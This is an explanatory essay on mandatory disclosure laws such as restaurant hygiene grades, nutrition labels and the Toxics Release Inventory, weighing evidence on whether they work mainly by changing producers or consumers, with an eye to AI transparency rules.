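# Disclosure laws that changed producers more than consumers, and what they imply for frontier AI transparency rules

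## What is a targeted transparency law?

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post in their windows a card showing the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. County inspectors had already been visiting kitchens, but their findings had stayed in government files. The cards let passersby see the result before deciding where to eat.

The grade card is an example of targeted transparency, a legal duty on named organisations to publish specified facts in a standard form, meant to reduce a specific risk or improve a service. Fung, Graham and Weil named such laws in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and treated them as a single kind of policy, although American legislators had been passing them piecemeal for decades. Congress passed laws requiring public companies to publish their accounts (1933 and 1934), factories to report releases of toxic chemicals (1986), and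 makers of packaged food to print nutrition labels (1990). More recently, California has placed a similar duty on developers of the largest AI models.

Restaurant hygiene grade cards can make eating out safer in two ways. Diners may avoid restaurants with a C, which is a consumer response, or restaurants may clean up their kitchens, which is a producer response. Researchers usually attribute most of the benefit of several of the best-known disclosure laws to producer responses. Anyone hoping to apply such a law to a new industry has reason to check whether the evidence supports them.

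### How it differs from other rules

American governments have tried most regulatory tools on workplace safety, which makes the tools easy to compare. A standard prescribes conduct or a result, such as a safety shield on a machine or a limit on dust in the air. A tax leaves the conduct open and charges for the outcome. Workers' compensation insurance operates as a kind of injury tax, because employers with worse injury records pay higher premiums. In 1983 the federal safety agency added a disclosure rule requiring employers to give workers data sheets on the hazardous chemicals around them. The rule's effect depended on how workers and employers used the sheets.

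A ban takes the hazard off the market. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives mercury in food as a case where a ban is better than disclosure, because people would respond to the information unevenly and some would keep eating mercury.

Targeted transparency gives people facts they can compare across firms, in order to change particular choices. Two other policies are easily confused with it. A general warning, such as the choking-hazard label on a bag of marbles, gives an instruction based on officials' judgment but leaves out the facts behind it. A freedom-of-information right opens government files to anyone who asks, but its purpose is openness itself.

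A manager facing a standard or a tax knows what the government wants and the consequences of falling short. Under a disclosure law, the manager has to infer these from the reactions of customers, investors or neighbours, and may lawfully do nothing beyond publishing. Legislators often combine these tools, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which rule changed firms' behaviour. The Los Angeles card, for example, reported how well a restaurant complied with a hygiene code that inspectors already enforced.

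### The parts of a disclosure law

A legislator drafting one of these laws has to settle who must disclose, which fact, in what form, to whom, and who checks. (The list in *Full Disclosure* differs slightly. It begins with the purpose of the policy and has no entry for the audience, which most of the laws describe only as "the public".)

Each decision can weaken the law. For example, the nutrition-labelling law of 1990 exempted restaurants, where Americans spent about half of their food budgets. A firm may already have the fact it must disclose, as with company accounts, or it may have to start measuring something new, which costs money. Fung and colleagues observe that firms that cannot stop a disclosure law try to narrow what it covers.

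A disclosure's form includes the unit of measurement, how often the firm must update it, and where it appears. Diners can see a restaurant's grade at a glance if it is posted on the door, but few will search for it in an online database. A letter grade is simple, but it hides the detail and replaces the diner's own weighting of the faults with an official's. Where the data cannot be simplified, disclosure depends heavily on intermediaries, such as community groups and stock analysts, to translate it for everyone else.

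Checking was easy in Los Angeles because the county's own inspectors produced the grades. Most of the laws rely instead on figures that the disclosing firm compiles, and somebody has to audit those figures. For years the US Department of Labor reviewed only a small share of the financial reports that trade unions had to file, and many arrived late or incomplete.

### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues call the intended mechanism the action cycle. First, the discloser, which is the firm or body under the duty, publishes the fact. Users notice it and weigh it, and some change their behaviour. Users are anyone who acts on the information, including shoppers, investors, journalists, neighbours, regulators and rivals. The discloser notices the change, attributes it to the right cause, and alters its product or practice. The next disclosure covers the altered product or practice, and the cycle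 repeats.

The process can fail at any step. Shoppers may ignore the label on cookies and buy on taste and price. They may read it and switch to a cookie with less sugar but more saturated fat, or eat so many of the leaner cookies that they end up no healthier. In those last two cases the law has changed behavior without improving health, which the paper classes as having an effect but not being effective. A manufacturer whose sugary cereal is losing sales may blame a competitor's advertising when the label was the cause.

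On this account, the loop keeps going when the new information becomes embedded in the way people already make the decision. For users, this depends on whether they value the information, whether it reaches them in a usable form when and where they choose, and whether they understand it. The restaurant card does well on all three, since diners dislike filth, pass the card on their way in, and know from school what a C means. The same conditions apply to the discloser, but the information it needs is how users react. A carmaker with a design cycle of three or four years, for instance, cannot respond quickly when buyers turn away from models that tend to roll over.

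Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, call embeddedness on both sides "the most important condition" for success. In the book they go further and call it necessary, though not sufficient. They scored eight American laws on embeddedness and compared the scores with ratings, based on existing studies, of how well each law had worked.

| Law | Embedded among users | Embedded among disclosers | Authors' rating |
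|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High | High | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene (Los Angeles) | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending | Moderate to high, through third parties | Low day to day, high during mergers | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | High for some, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
| Toxic releases | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
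| Workplace chemicals | Low for workers, moderate for firms choosing suppliers | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Surgical death rates (New York, Pennsylvania) | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Plant closings | Low | Low | Ineffective |

The top and bottom of the table fit the theory, but the middle fits less well. The disclosure laws for toxic releases and surgical death rates have identical scores on both kinds of embeddedness, yet the first rates as moderately effective and the second as a failure. Their scores differ only on a third factor, how reliably the reactions of users and firms would serve the law's purpose, and there the toxic releases law scores slightly better.

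The book's explanation for toxic releases is that regulators and members of Congress used the figures, even though home buyers and shoppers did not, and that some executives acted before anyone had reacted because they expected bad publicity. This is plausible, but it stretches the theory well beyond ordinary people changing their routines. A theory that can count a feared reaction as an embedded one is also difficult to prove wrong.

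### What a comparison of cases can show

The 2007 book covers eighteen policies, fifteen American and three international. Fung and colleagues chose mature policies from different fields that had potentially important consequences and had already been rigorously studied. They read the legislative histories and several hundred empirical studies, and interviewed policymakers, scholars, users and disclosers. This method is well suited to showing how such laws work and where they tend to fail, because it follows each one through the whole cycle.

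The paper cannot show how often targeted transparency laws work. It acknowledges that it used no random sample and did no formal meta-analysis to statistically pool the results of separate studies. The same researchers counted 133 federal policies of this kind adopted between 1996 and 2005 alone, according to The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*, and laws that attract rigorous study may well differ from the rest. Eight scored cases are also too few to separate the effect of embeddedness, or how well a law's information fits into people's routines, from other differences between settings such as restaurants and chemical plants. The researchers judged both the embeddedness and the success of each law, so knowing how a law had turned out could have influenced their judgment of its embeddedness.

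The economist Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution gave the harshest reading. In *The Efficacy of Information Policy* (2008), he objected that the book offers no quantitative basis for calling any of the laws a success. After reviewing much of the same literature, he concluded that there was no persuasive evidence for any of them. But he called for more research, and he listed the restaurant cards among policies whose effects remained in doubt rather than calling them a failure.

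### Why firms do not disclose unasked

Economic theory gives a reason to doubt the premise of disclosure laws, that firms would otherwise withhold the information. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out conditions under which firms reveal their quality even when no law requires it. Economists call this argument unravelling.

Suppose five restaurants serve meals that a fully informed diner would value at $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50, and that the differences come entirely from hygiene. Diners know these values but not which restaurant is which, so they will pay the average, $30, at any restaurant that discloses nothing. The $40 and $50 restaurants therefore prove how clean they are so that they can charge more. Diners infer that any restaurant that hasn't disclosed is one of the other three, and the price they will pay there drops to $20. The $30 restaurant can then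 charge more by proving its hygiene too. That lowers the price to $15, so the $20 restaurant does the same, and diners can infer that the one remaining restaurant is the $10 one. A law requiring grade cards would add paperwork without telling diners anything new.

The argument needs several assumptions, and most of them fail somewhere in practice:

- Disclosure must be free, or nearly so. If proof costs $12 a meal, the $50 restaurant still discloses, and so does the $40 one once the price for silence has dropped to $25. The $30 restaurant would keep $18 by disclosing and gets $20 by staying silent. The process stops there, and the dirtiest kitchen shelters behind two better ones.
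- Diners must be able to verify the claim. Otherwise every restaurant claims to be spotless, diners pay all of them $30, and the cleanest may give up the expense of being clean. George Akerlof described the same trap in the market for used cars.
- Buyers must notice silence and read it as bad news. If diners go on paying $30 to any restaurant without a card, three of the five never have a reason to put one up.
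- The firm must already know the fact. Many companies first added up their toxic emissions when the law of 1986 made them.
- The person who suffers the harm must be the one who buys. A factory's neighbours are often not its customers, and they have no price to withhold.

Competition can also suppress a fact that most firms would be glad to publish. Winston, though a sceptic, thinks this could happen in fast food, where a chain that raised the subject of unsafe kitchens would damage the whole trade's reputation and invite retaliation from its rivals. He suggests that a mandate might help in such a market because it makes every firm disclose at once. Elsewhere he expects advertising, the press, word of mouth and the threat of lawsuits to bring out most of the important facts, and he complains that *Full Disclosure* supports its case for a widespread information problem with anecdotes such as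 Enron, the energy trader that hid its losses from investors until it collapsed in 2001. Both sides accept that markets sometimes fail to reveal important facts, but they disagree about how often this happens and whether a government can do better.

### Three ways of measuring an effect

Researchers who try to settle such disagreements with data lean on a few techniques.

An event study measures how a share price moved around an announcement, compared with the move expected from the market as a whole. If a firm's shares normally track the market, but fall 2 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent and a newspaper names the firm among the worst polluters, the estimated loss is 3 percentage points. This figure reflects investors' expectations, which may differ from what the firm went on to do, and it leaves out anything investors had already guessed.

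Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place or group subject to a rule with the change in one that is not. If hospital admissions for food poisoning fall from 100 to 80 in a county with grade cards, and from 100 to 90 in a similar county without them, the estimated effect is a fall of 10. The estimate is sound only if admissions would have changed by the same amount in both counties without the cards. This condition is important for Los Angeles, which introduced the cards while food-borne illness was declining nationally.

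A placebo test repeats the analysis where no rule changed, for example in the same county two years before the cards. It should show no effect. If it shows one, the method is probably measuring something other than the rule's effect.

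## How can disclosure change producers when few consumers react?

Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease. Suppose a government makes biscuit manufacturers print the amount on each packet, and a year later people are eating less trans fat. Shoppers may have switched to other biscuits, or manufacturers may have reformulated, changing the ingredients of products they continue to sell. Simple arithmetic shows how much each contributed.

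### Splitting a fall in exposure

Let s be a biscuit's share of the market and q the grams of trans fat in one serving. Average exposure, E, is the trans fat in the average serving sold:

E = Σ s·q

The symbol Σ means adding up s·q over every biscuit on sale. If market shares change by Δs and recipes by Δq, exposure changes by

ΔE = Σ s·Δq + Σ q·Δs + Σ Δs·Δq

The producer part, Σ s·Δq, is the change that would have occurred if everyone had kept buying the same biscuits. The consumer part, Σ q·Δs, is the change that would have occurred if every recipe had stayed the same. The cross term, Σ Δs·Δq, covers cases where both changed, such as shoppers abandoning a biscuit whose recipe has improved.

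An invented market has two biscuits. Biscuit A has 3 g of trans fat and 60 per cent of sales, and biscuit B has no trans fat and 40 per cent of sales, so E, the average weighted by sales, is 1.8 g. If the label leads shoppers to shift 5 points of market share from A to B, E falls to 1.65 g, or by 8 per cent. If nobody switches but the maker of A cuts its trans fat to 0.4 g, E falls to 0.24 g, or by 87 per cent. Switching alone would achieve the same reduction only if A's share fell from 60 per cent to 8 per cent.

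If biscuit A is reformulated and some shoppers also stop buying it, E ends at 0.22 g. The producer part of the change is −1.56 g, the consumer part is −0.15 g and the cross term is +0.13 g. The cross term cancels most of the consumer part because A now contains only 0.4 g, so switching away from it reduces E very little.

The identity shows where a change occurred but not who caused it. If A's maker reformulates because sales are slipping, the improvement counts as the producer part even though shoppers prompted it. Conversely, if A's maker leaves A unchanged and launches biscuit C, which has no trans fat and takes 20 points of share from A, exposure falls to 1.2 g. The whole fall counts as the consumer part, although nobody could have switched to C before the firm made it.

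E also covers only one hazard in the average serving, so it would not reflect a manufacturer replacing trans fat with saturated fat, or any change in how much people eat.

### Why a few attentive buyers can be enough

A small minority of customers can bring in enough profit to make reformulating worthwhile. Suppose A sells 10 million packs a year at a margin of $0.50 each, and 3 per cent of its buyers would leave because of the label. Losing them would cost $150,000 a year. If a new recipe keeps them and costs $200,000 once, with no later costs, it pays for itself in 16 months. The other 97 per cent then get the healthier biscuit too, even if they never read the label.

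A researcher studying sales in this case might find no consumer response, because the 3 per cent never had to leave. Shoppers could therefore be the reason for the new recipe even when there is only weak evidence that they switched.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Yearly gain from reformulating | Time to recover $200,000 |
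|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | 16 months |
| 0.5% of buyers would leave, instead of 3% | $25,000 | 8 years |
| A sells 1 million packs, instead of 10 million | $15,000 | 13 years |
| The new fat costs 1 cent more per pack | $50,000 | 4 years |
| The new fat costs 2 cents more per pack | −$50,000 | Never |
| 3% of buyers dislike the new taste and leave | $0 | Never |

A small permanent cost deters reformulation more than a large one-off cost. Reformulation becomes unprofitable once the new fat adds 1.5 cents to each pack, however little the recipe costs to develop. A small manufacturer has less reason to reformulate than a large one because it spreads the same development cost over fewer packs. Attentive buyers put pressure on a firm only if they can switch to a biscuit with less trans fat. If every rival biscuit contains just as much, they have no reason to leave, although the first firm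 to reformulate could then win its rivals' attentive customers.

Economists have long argued that a few consumers who read carefully can pressure sellers into improving what they offer everyone. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), two law professors and prominent critics of disclosure laws, doubt this in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They point out that the argument works only if sellers cannot tell readers from non-readers. One cable company's contract, for instance, let customers opt out of an arbitration clause by notifying the company, so the clause still bound customers who hadn't read the contract.

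Biscuits are a more favourable case, since every buyer gets the same product. Even so, A's maker could launch a separate trans-fat-free line for the attentive 3 per cent and keep the original recipe for everyone else. Average exposure would then fall only from 1.8 g to about 1.75 g.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that if enough careful readers existed to influence sellers, sellers would disclose without a law. This is the unravelling argument again, and it requires buyers to treat silence as bad news. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure laws, give evidence that buyers often don't. Film studios sometimes keep a film from critics because they expect terrible reviews, and such films initially do better than films that critics have seen and panned. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States,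 makers of the fattier salad dressings left the fat content off. Their sales fell once they had to print it, which suggests that buyers cared about fat but had not taken the missing figure as a bad sign.

### Other routes to a producer response

People other than customers also use published figures, and they too may give managers a reason to change a product. The hazard falls whichever users prompted the change, so researchers who see only the fall cannot tell who prompted it. They have to look at when firms changed their products and which firms changed them most.

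Managers often know well in advance that they will have to publish a figure, so they have reason to start cleaning up early if the work takes time and the first figures are likely to make headlines. According to research that Weil and colleagues cite, water agencies acted pre-emptively on contaminants in drinking water, like the executives who cut toxic releases for fear of bad publicity. The clearest sign of anticipation is a fall in the measured quantity between a rule's announcement and the first publication. Such a fall cannot be a reaction to the published figures, but it doesn't show whose reaction the managers feared. It can also be hard to detect, because many firms have no comparable measurements from before the rule.

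Investors may read a high figure as a forecast of clean-up bills, lawsuits or stricter regulation. If they sell, the share price drops, and executives who own shares or need to raise capital have a reason to lower the figure. If this is how disclosure works, the firms whose shares fell furthest should make the largest cuts, and privately owned firms with similar hazards should make smaller ones. Researchers have looked for this pattern among companies in the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register that Congress created with its 1986 law on toxic chemicals.

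A standard figure also lets journalists rank firms. Managers of the worst-ranked plants may then face angry neighbours or awkward questions from staff. If this pressure affects firms, the one ranked tenth in a newspaper's list of the ten worst should reduce its figure more than the one in eleventh place, even though the two started with almost the same figure.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe a similar comparison among doctors whom the drug industry paid as speakers. The names and earnings of the eight highest-paid doctors were published in 2009. The following year, payments to them fell significantly compared with payments to the next eight, whose names stayed private. But sixteen doctors are a tiny sample, and the highest earners in any one year tend to earn less the year after, even if nobody names them.

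Regulators and litigants can penalize producers even when consumers don't react. An inspector with hundreds of factories to cover can use published figures to choose which to visit first, and a lawyer can use them to show that a company knew about a danger. If they do, inspections and lawsuits should become more common among the worst performers after publication, and firms should improve most where enforcement is strict or suing is easy. If officials already had the figures, publication adds little except public pressure to use them.

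Large buyers can push producers to change even when the public pays very little attention. A supermarket chain that buys a fifth of biscuit A's output is worth $1 million a year to its maker, and only one person at the chain has to read the label. Suppliers that depend on a few such customers should change before those that sell directly to the public, and purchasing contracts should start to include limits on the hazard. Rivals may also use the figures to advertise against a competitor, or to learn that a cleaner process is feasible and copy it. Changes would then spread through an industry even if the public paid no attention.

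Someone with expertise can play a similar part inside a firm. Loewenstein and colleagues quote the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, who says the workplace safety rule on hazardous chemicals seems to influence employers more than employees. She adds that it has more effect where a union can interpret the data.

Some managers discover a hazard only because the law makes them measure it. A manager adding up a factory's emissions for the first time may find that expensive solvent is escaping through a faulty valve, and that fixing it would save more than it costs. This doesn't depend on outsiders seeing the results, so a law that made firms measure their emissions but let them keep the results secret should lead to the same improvement. Firms that were already measuring should improve much less.

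### The telltale-heart effect

Managers may also change a product because they overestimate how many people are watching. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale-heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floorboards. They suggest that sellers may overestimate how much the public notices, much as people tend to overestimate how many others are looking at them. Another possible explanation they give is that sellers feel guilty about what they have to disclose.

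Researchers have found that disclosure clearly changed what producers did in some industries, even though customers responded little. For example, most studies find that calorie counts on menus have at most a modest effect on what people order. Yet Namba and colleagues compared archived fast-food menus from 2005 to 2011 and found that five chains with outlets subject to labelling laws had added more healthy main dishes than four chains with no such outlets.

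This is weaker evidence than a recipe change would be. The change in average calories per main dish did not differ between the two groups, presumably because the highest-calorie dishes under the labelling laws gained calories. A chain that adds a salad also reduces its customers' average calorie intake only if some of them order it.

Household appliances provide a stronger case. Studies have found fairly little evidence that energy labels sway buyers, but much more that they influence manufacturers. After labels became compulsory in the United States, manufacturers' work on energy efficiency responded much more to energy prices. In the European Union, a shift to more efficient appliances began right after labelling, and so many models eventually earned an A that regulators had to add A+ and A++.

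The telltale-heart effect predicts a strong response from producers and a weak one from consumers, but so do most of the other routes. A study of shoppers could easily miss a 3 per cent loss of customers that would cost the biscuit maker $150,000 a year. To show that managers were mistaken, researchers would have to ask them how many customers they expected to react, count how many did, and check whether the managers who overestimated most had changed their products most. Loewenstein and colleagues have no such evidence. They call the menu and appliance studies "suggestive", and in 2014 they knew of no field experiment that had studied buyers and sellers together.

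They also doubt that the effect will last once sellers find out how little the public cares. Film studios that hide bad films from critics seem to have judged their audiences' inattention correctly, perhaps because they get quick feedback from box-office figures. But a firm that has already paid for a new recipe has little reason to go back to the old one, especially if that means printing a worse number. The healthier biscuit could therefore stay on sale even after the firm realizes it overestimated how much consumers care.

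Disclosure can also make disclosers behave worse. In experiments by Cain and colleagues, which the same review describes, advisers stood to gain by misleading the people they advised. Disclosing this conflict of interest left the recipients worse off and the advisers better off. In a related survey, people judged an inflated estimate less unethical if the recipient knew about the adviser's incentive. Some advisers seem to feel that a warning relieves them of the duty to be fair, which psychologists call moral licensing. In the exposure identity, the producer part would then have the wrong sign.

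### The objection that nobody reads disclosures

Mandated disclosure depends on a chain of steps, as in the action cycle, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the steps are too many and too difficult for the whole chain to succeed often. Most people dislike making complicated decisions in unfamiliar fields, and they face too many disclosures to read more than a few. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

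They have strong evidence that few people read disclosures. One software company hid an offer of $1,000 in its licence agreement, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later. A study of online shoppers found that about one in a thousand opened the terms and conditions, which averaged more than 2,000 words, and that those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on the page. Higher stakes do not solve the problem. In a large study of breast-cancer patients, fewer than half understood the survival rates, although the patients thought the subject important and had consulted many sources.

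Disclosure can work even when few people read it, if producers respond, and this answers one part of the critique. Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge a disclosure by whether its readers make better decisions. By that standard the biscuit label fails with 97 buyers in 100, yet reformulation cuts average exposure by 87 per cent. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, Craswell (2013) distinguishes static disclosures, which are meant to help people choose among products already on sale, from dynamic disclosures, which are meant to give sellers a stronger incentive to improve their products. He agrees with much of the critique but calls the claim that disclosures almost never work "far too broad".

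Another response, *Disclosure as Distribution*, accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of systematically ignoring these dynamic benefits. This is a little unfair, because their 2010 article considers the case for attentive readers and accepts that hospital report cards might improve care even if patients rarely read them. But they add that providers may instead neglect whatever the report card leaves out, or become reluctant to treat very sick patients. They also call nutrition labelling "relatively successful", though they warn that people may have been moving towards low-fat food anyway.

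Much of the critique still holds. If a disclosure is meant to let people decide for themselves, they need to understand it, and a better product is no substitute. This applies to a patient consenting to surgery and to a suspect hearing his rights from a police officer, where there is no product to improve. Producers also respond only if somebody reacts to the disclosure or managers believe that somebody will. Sellers know that the terms of a software licence may draw no reaction.

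A producer response also does not show that disclosure was the best policy. A legal limit of 0.4 g would also have brought average exposure down to 0.24 g, without relying on a manager's guess about 3 per cent of customers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that legislators choose disclosure because it looks cheap and offends nobody, and that it then crowds out better regulation. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to work out which problems need a meaningful response and what kind would help. Loewenstein and colleagues describe themselves as strong proponents of disclosure, but they also worry that it will replace more effective rules.

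Defenders of disclosure can also argue that a label can affect people who don't read it carefully. In *TMI?* (2015), Bubb accepts the critique of disclosures meant to support careful decisions, but argues that others work by drawing attention to something. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6 per cent. Customers knew no more about how many calories their orders contained, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice. A comprehension test would have missed this effect. Bubb therefore rejects a general presumption against disclosure and asks for rigorous evidence on which disclosures work.

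## Did the Toxics Release Inventory make factories pollute less?

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people nearby. The United States had already had a toxic disaster at Love Canal in New York State, where homes stood beside a chemical dump. The two disasters made it clear that people often did not know which toxic substances were around them, and that this left towns unprepared for an accident.

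Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act made communities plan for accidental releases and created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that factories release in ordinary operation. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003) explains that regulators hoped firms would release less once the public could see the figures, even without formal limits on releases. Plants first counted their releases for 1987, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the results in June 1989.

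### How plants report

At first, only manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees had to report. A plant files a separate form for each listed chemical that it makes, processes or otherwise uses in amounts above a threshold. The form gives the plant's name and address and how many pounds of the chemical it released that year. The list began with about 300 chemicals and had more than 600 by 1995. According to *Toxic Assets* (Sanders 2012), the threshold was 75,000 pounds in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third, and then stayed there for some time.

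The threshold applies to the amount of a chemical that a plant handles, not the amount it releases. Under the 25,000-pound threshold, a plant that processes 24,000 pounds and releases 5,000 through its chimney doesn't have to file a report, while a plant that processes 30,000 pounds and releases 10 does.

Firms compile the figures themselves and do not have to measure their releases, and many estimate them from production levels or with engineering formulas. *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information* (Harrison and Antweiler, 2001), a study of Canada's version of the register, reports that EPA inspects only about 3 per cent of the reports it receives each year. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) calls the American data "riddled with errors". Some plants, for instance, reported a total smaller than the sum of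 their releases to air, water and land. Researchers widely regard the 1987 figures as unreliable, and official trends usually start from 1988.

In the early years, anyone who wanted the data had to order a printed copy from EPA, so most people probably learned about local releases from newspapers. The Los Angeles Times printed a list of "Leaders in Toxic Releases" with the plants' names and addresses, the chemicals, and their health effects. Bui and Mayer counted more than 430 reports on the Inventory in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995, and local papers ran many more.

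### The fall in reported releases

Reported releases fell by 43 per cent between 1988 and 1999, and many people credited the Inventory. Carol Browner, who ran EPA for most of the 1990s, called it one of the country's most effective ways of protecting public health. In 2000 Archon Fung and Dara O'Rourke wrote that it had arguably "dramatically outperformed all other EPA regulations" over the previous decade (quoted in Harrison and Antweiler). *Full Disclosure*, which Fung later co-wrote, rates the law as only moderately effective.

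Anyone who tries to extend the series beyond 1999 has to deal with repeated changes in what plants must report.

| Reporting year | Change in coverage |
|---|---|
| 1988 and 1989 | The threshold drops from 75,000 pounds to 50,000, then to 25,000 |
| Mid-1990s | The list of chemicals roughly doubles, and federal facilities have to report |
| 1998 | Seven industries join, including metal mining and power plants that burn coal or oil |
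| 2000 | Much lower thresholds for lead (100 pounds), mercury (10 pounds) and some dioxins (0.1 gram) |
| 2020 onwards | EPA adds new PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, almost every year |
| 2022 | Natural gas processing plants join |

The 1998 change alone nearly tripled the national total, to 7.3 billion pounds, in a year when releases from the original manufacturing industries fell by 90 million pounds. The total alone would have suggested that American industry had suddenly become much dirtier. The lower thresholds of 1988 and 1989 also brought in more plants, so they cannot explain the 43 per cent fall and, if anything, made it look smaller than it was.

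For 2023, the latest year that EPA had analysed in full by January 2026, 21,669 facilities reported releases of 3.3 billion pounds. Excluding gas processing plants, EPA puts the fall over ten years at 21 per cent. EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis* gives a fall of 54 per cent over 25 years, during which the economy grew by 75 per cent.

These totals now mostly reflect mines and power stations. Land disposal makes up about two-thirds of the releases, and metal mining accounts for most of that. The largest cut in air releases since 2014 came from electric utilities, whose total releases fell by 63 per cent. Only power plants that burn coal or oil have to report, so a plant that converts to natural gas disappears from the register. American utilities were moving from coal to gas throughout this period, mainly because of cost and regulation, so it would be a mistake to read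 their figures as a response to disclosure. Most of the research covers the years up to 1999, which are a better test because the reporting industries can be held constant.

### Investors and the press

Managers had reason to fear the first publication if investors treated the figures as news. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, used an event study of the June 1989 release to test whether they did. The more pollution a firm had reported, the more likely journalists were to write about it. The reporting firms' shares also did worse than the market's movement would predict, with an average loss of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. The loss was small for a large listed manufacturer, but it suggests investors had not already guessed the figures.

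Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the firms whose share prices dropped most on the day the inventory data was published later reduced their emissions by more than others in the same industry. Pressure from investors should produce this pattern.

Other causes could produce the same pattern. The firms with the most alarming figures may have had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate. Unusually high figures also tend to be followed by lower ones, even if nobody reacts to them. And if investors sold because they expected stricter regulation, that regulation could have caused the later cuts.

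In a 1998 study that Bui summarises, Khanna and colleagues followed chemical companies through several years of reports. They found that investors kept reacting after the first release, apparently because they could compare each firm with its own past record. Firms that lost market value then cut their on-site releases but sent more waste elsewhere, where it still had to be treated or buried.

Bui also found a statistical flaw in the share-price studies. A normal event study covers many firms whose news arrives on different days, so each firm provides more or less separate evidence. The Inventory's figures came out for every firm on the same day, so anything else that moved the shares of polluting industries that day would have moved many of them together.

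The flaw can matter a great deal. Suppose 100 firms' shares fall by an average of 0.5 per cent, and that a single share typically moves by 2 per cent a day for reasons unrelated to the market. If those movements are independent, the standard error of the average, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

2% × √(1/100) = 0.2%

The fall is then two and a half standard errors, which most researchers would accept as a real effect. But if the firms' movements have a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, the standard error becomes

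2% × √((1 + 99 × 0.1)/100) = 0.66%

The same fall is now smaller than one standard error, and nobody could distinguish it from an ordinary bad day for manufacturers.

When Bui corrected for this among petroleum companies, she found virtually no significant evidence of unusual returns around the publication dates. Companies that reported to the Inventory were hard to tell apart from companies that did not. Her analysis covers one industry with few firms, so it could easily miss a modest effect. It makes Hamilton's result for all industries less certain but does not show that he was wrong.

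Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011), in *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, followed thousands of plants after EPA lengthened the list of chemicals whose releases they had to report. Privately owned plants improved faster than those owned by listed companies, and made larger cuts in particularly harmful emissions. Pressure from investors should have produced the opposite pattern, because it should work best on listed companies.

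Plants close to their company's headquarters also improved faster than distant ones. Doshi and colleagues suggest that this is because senior managers live in the same community and hear the complaints, and because headquarters can more easily send expertise to a nearby plant. The 2011 draft's abstract reports that smaller plants improved faster, but its introduction reports that larger ones did.

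All the plants in this study faced the same new disclosure requirement, so comparing them shows which improved most, but not how much any of them would have improved without disclosure. The result for headquarters is consistent with managers caring about their standing among neighbours and colleagues, whether or not their company is publicly traded. A simpler possible explanation is that well-supported plants are better at cutting waste.

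Local newspapers may have added to the pressure. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that a plant with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of its toxic emissions. She assumes in her model that firms cut emissions to avoid such coverage, because bad publicity could drive customers away.

Customers had little opportunity to react. A shopper who disliked a factory's releases would have had to look up the plant, work out which products it made and remember them in the shop. Many of the plants sell chemicals or metal parts to other firms, and the public never sees their names. Even environmental labels on products, which are much easier to use, had not significantly affected markets, according to a 1997 international survey cited by Harrison and Antweiler.

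Some firms may still have worried about customers. In the early 1990s EPA invited companies to join a voluntary scheme called 33/50, in which they promised to cut releases of 17 chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995, compared with 1988. Two studies found that firms selling consumer products were more likely to join. These firms may have expected buyers to care, or wanted the good publicity that EPA offered. The scheme also makes it harder to tell how much credit the Inventory deserves for any cuts, because 33/50 was a separate government programme that used the Inventory to measure progress.

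### Neighbours and house prices

People who live near the plants have the most reason to read the Inventory. If they learned that local pollution was worse than they had thought, some would presumably pay less to live there, and house prices would fall. If releases then declined, prices should recover.

Bui and Mayer looked for both effects in Massachusetts between 1987 and 1992. They used price indexes based on repeat sales of the same homes, so that a change in the mix of houses sold would not look like a change in home values. They then compared price changes across ZIP codes, which removes the effect of permanent differences between places. Homes near factories may be cheap because they are small or far from parks, and comparing price levels could wrongly attribute their low prices to pollution.

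Bui and Mayer found that neither the first publication of the inventory nor the later reductions in releases had a significant effect on house prices. Even where releases fell by one standard deviation more than average, they could rule out a price rise of more than 0.5 per cent.

A null result like this is ambiguous, because buyers may already have known about the pollution or expected it to fall. Bui and Mayer tried to address this by looking separately at places where many people read newspapers, estimating how far the reported figures departed from what residents could have predicted, and checking whether prices changed before the reported figures did. None of these checks changed the result. Pollution also fell no more in communities that seemed better able to organise against a polluter.

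The 1998 expansion gave Sanders a cleaner test. Coal and oil power plants had been polluting for decades, so their neighbours were getting new information about existing pollution. Sanders used a difference-in-differences design to compare more than 1,000 ZIP codes across the country, some with newly reporting industries and some without. After the data came out, median house prices in the ZIP codes with those industries fell by 2–3 per cent relative to the others. Prices fell most where the reported figures had risen most.

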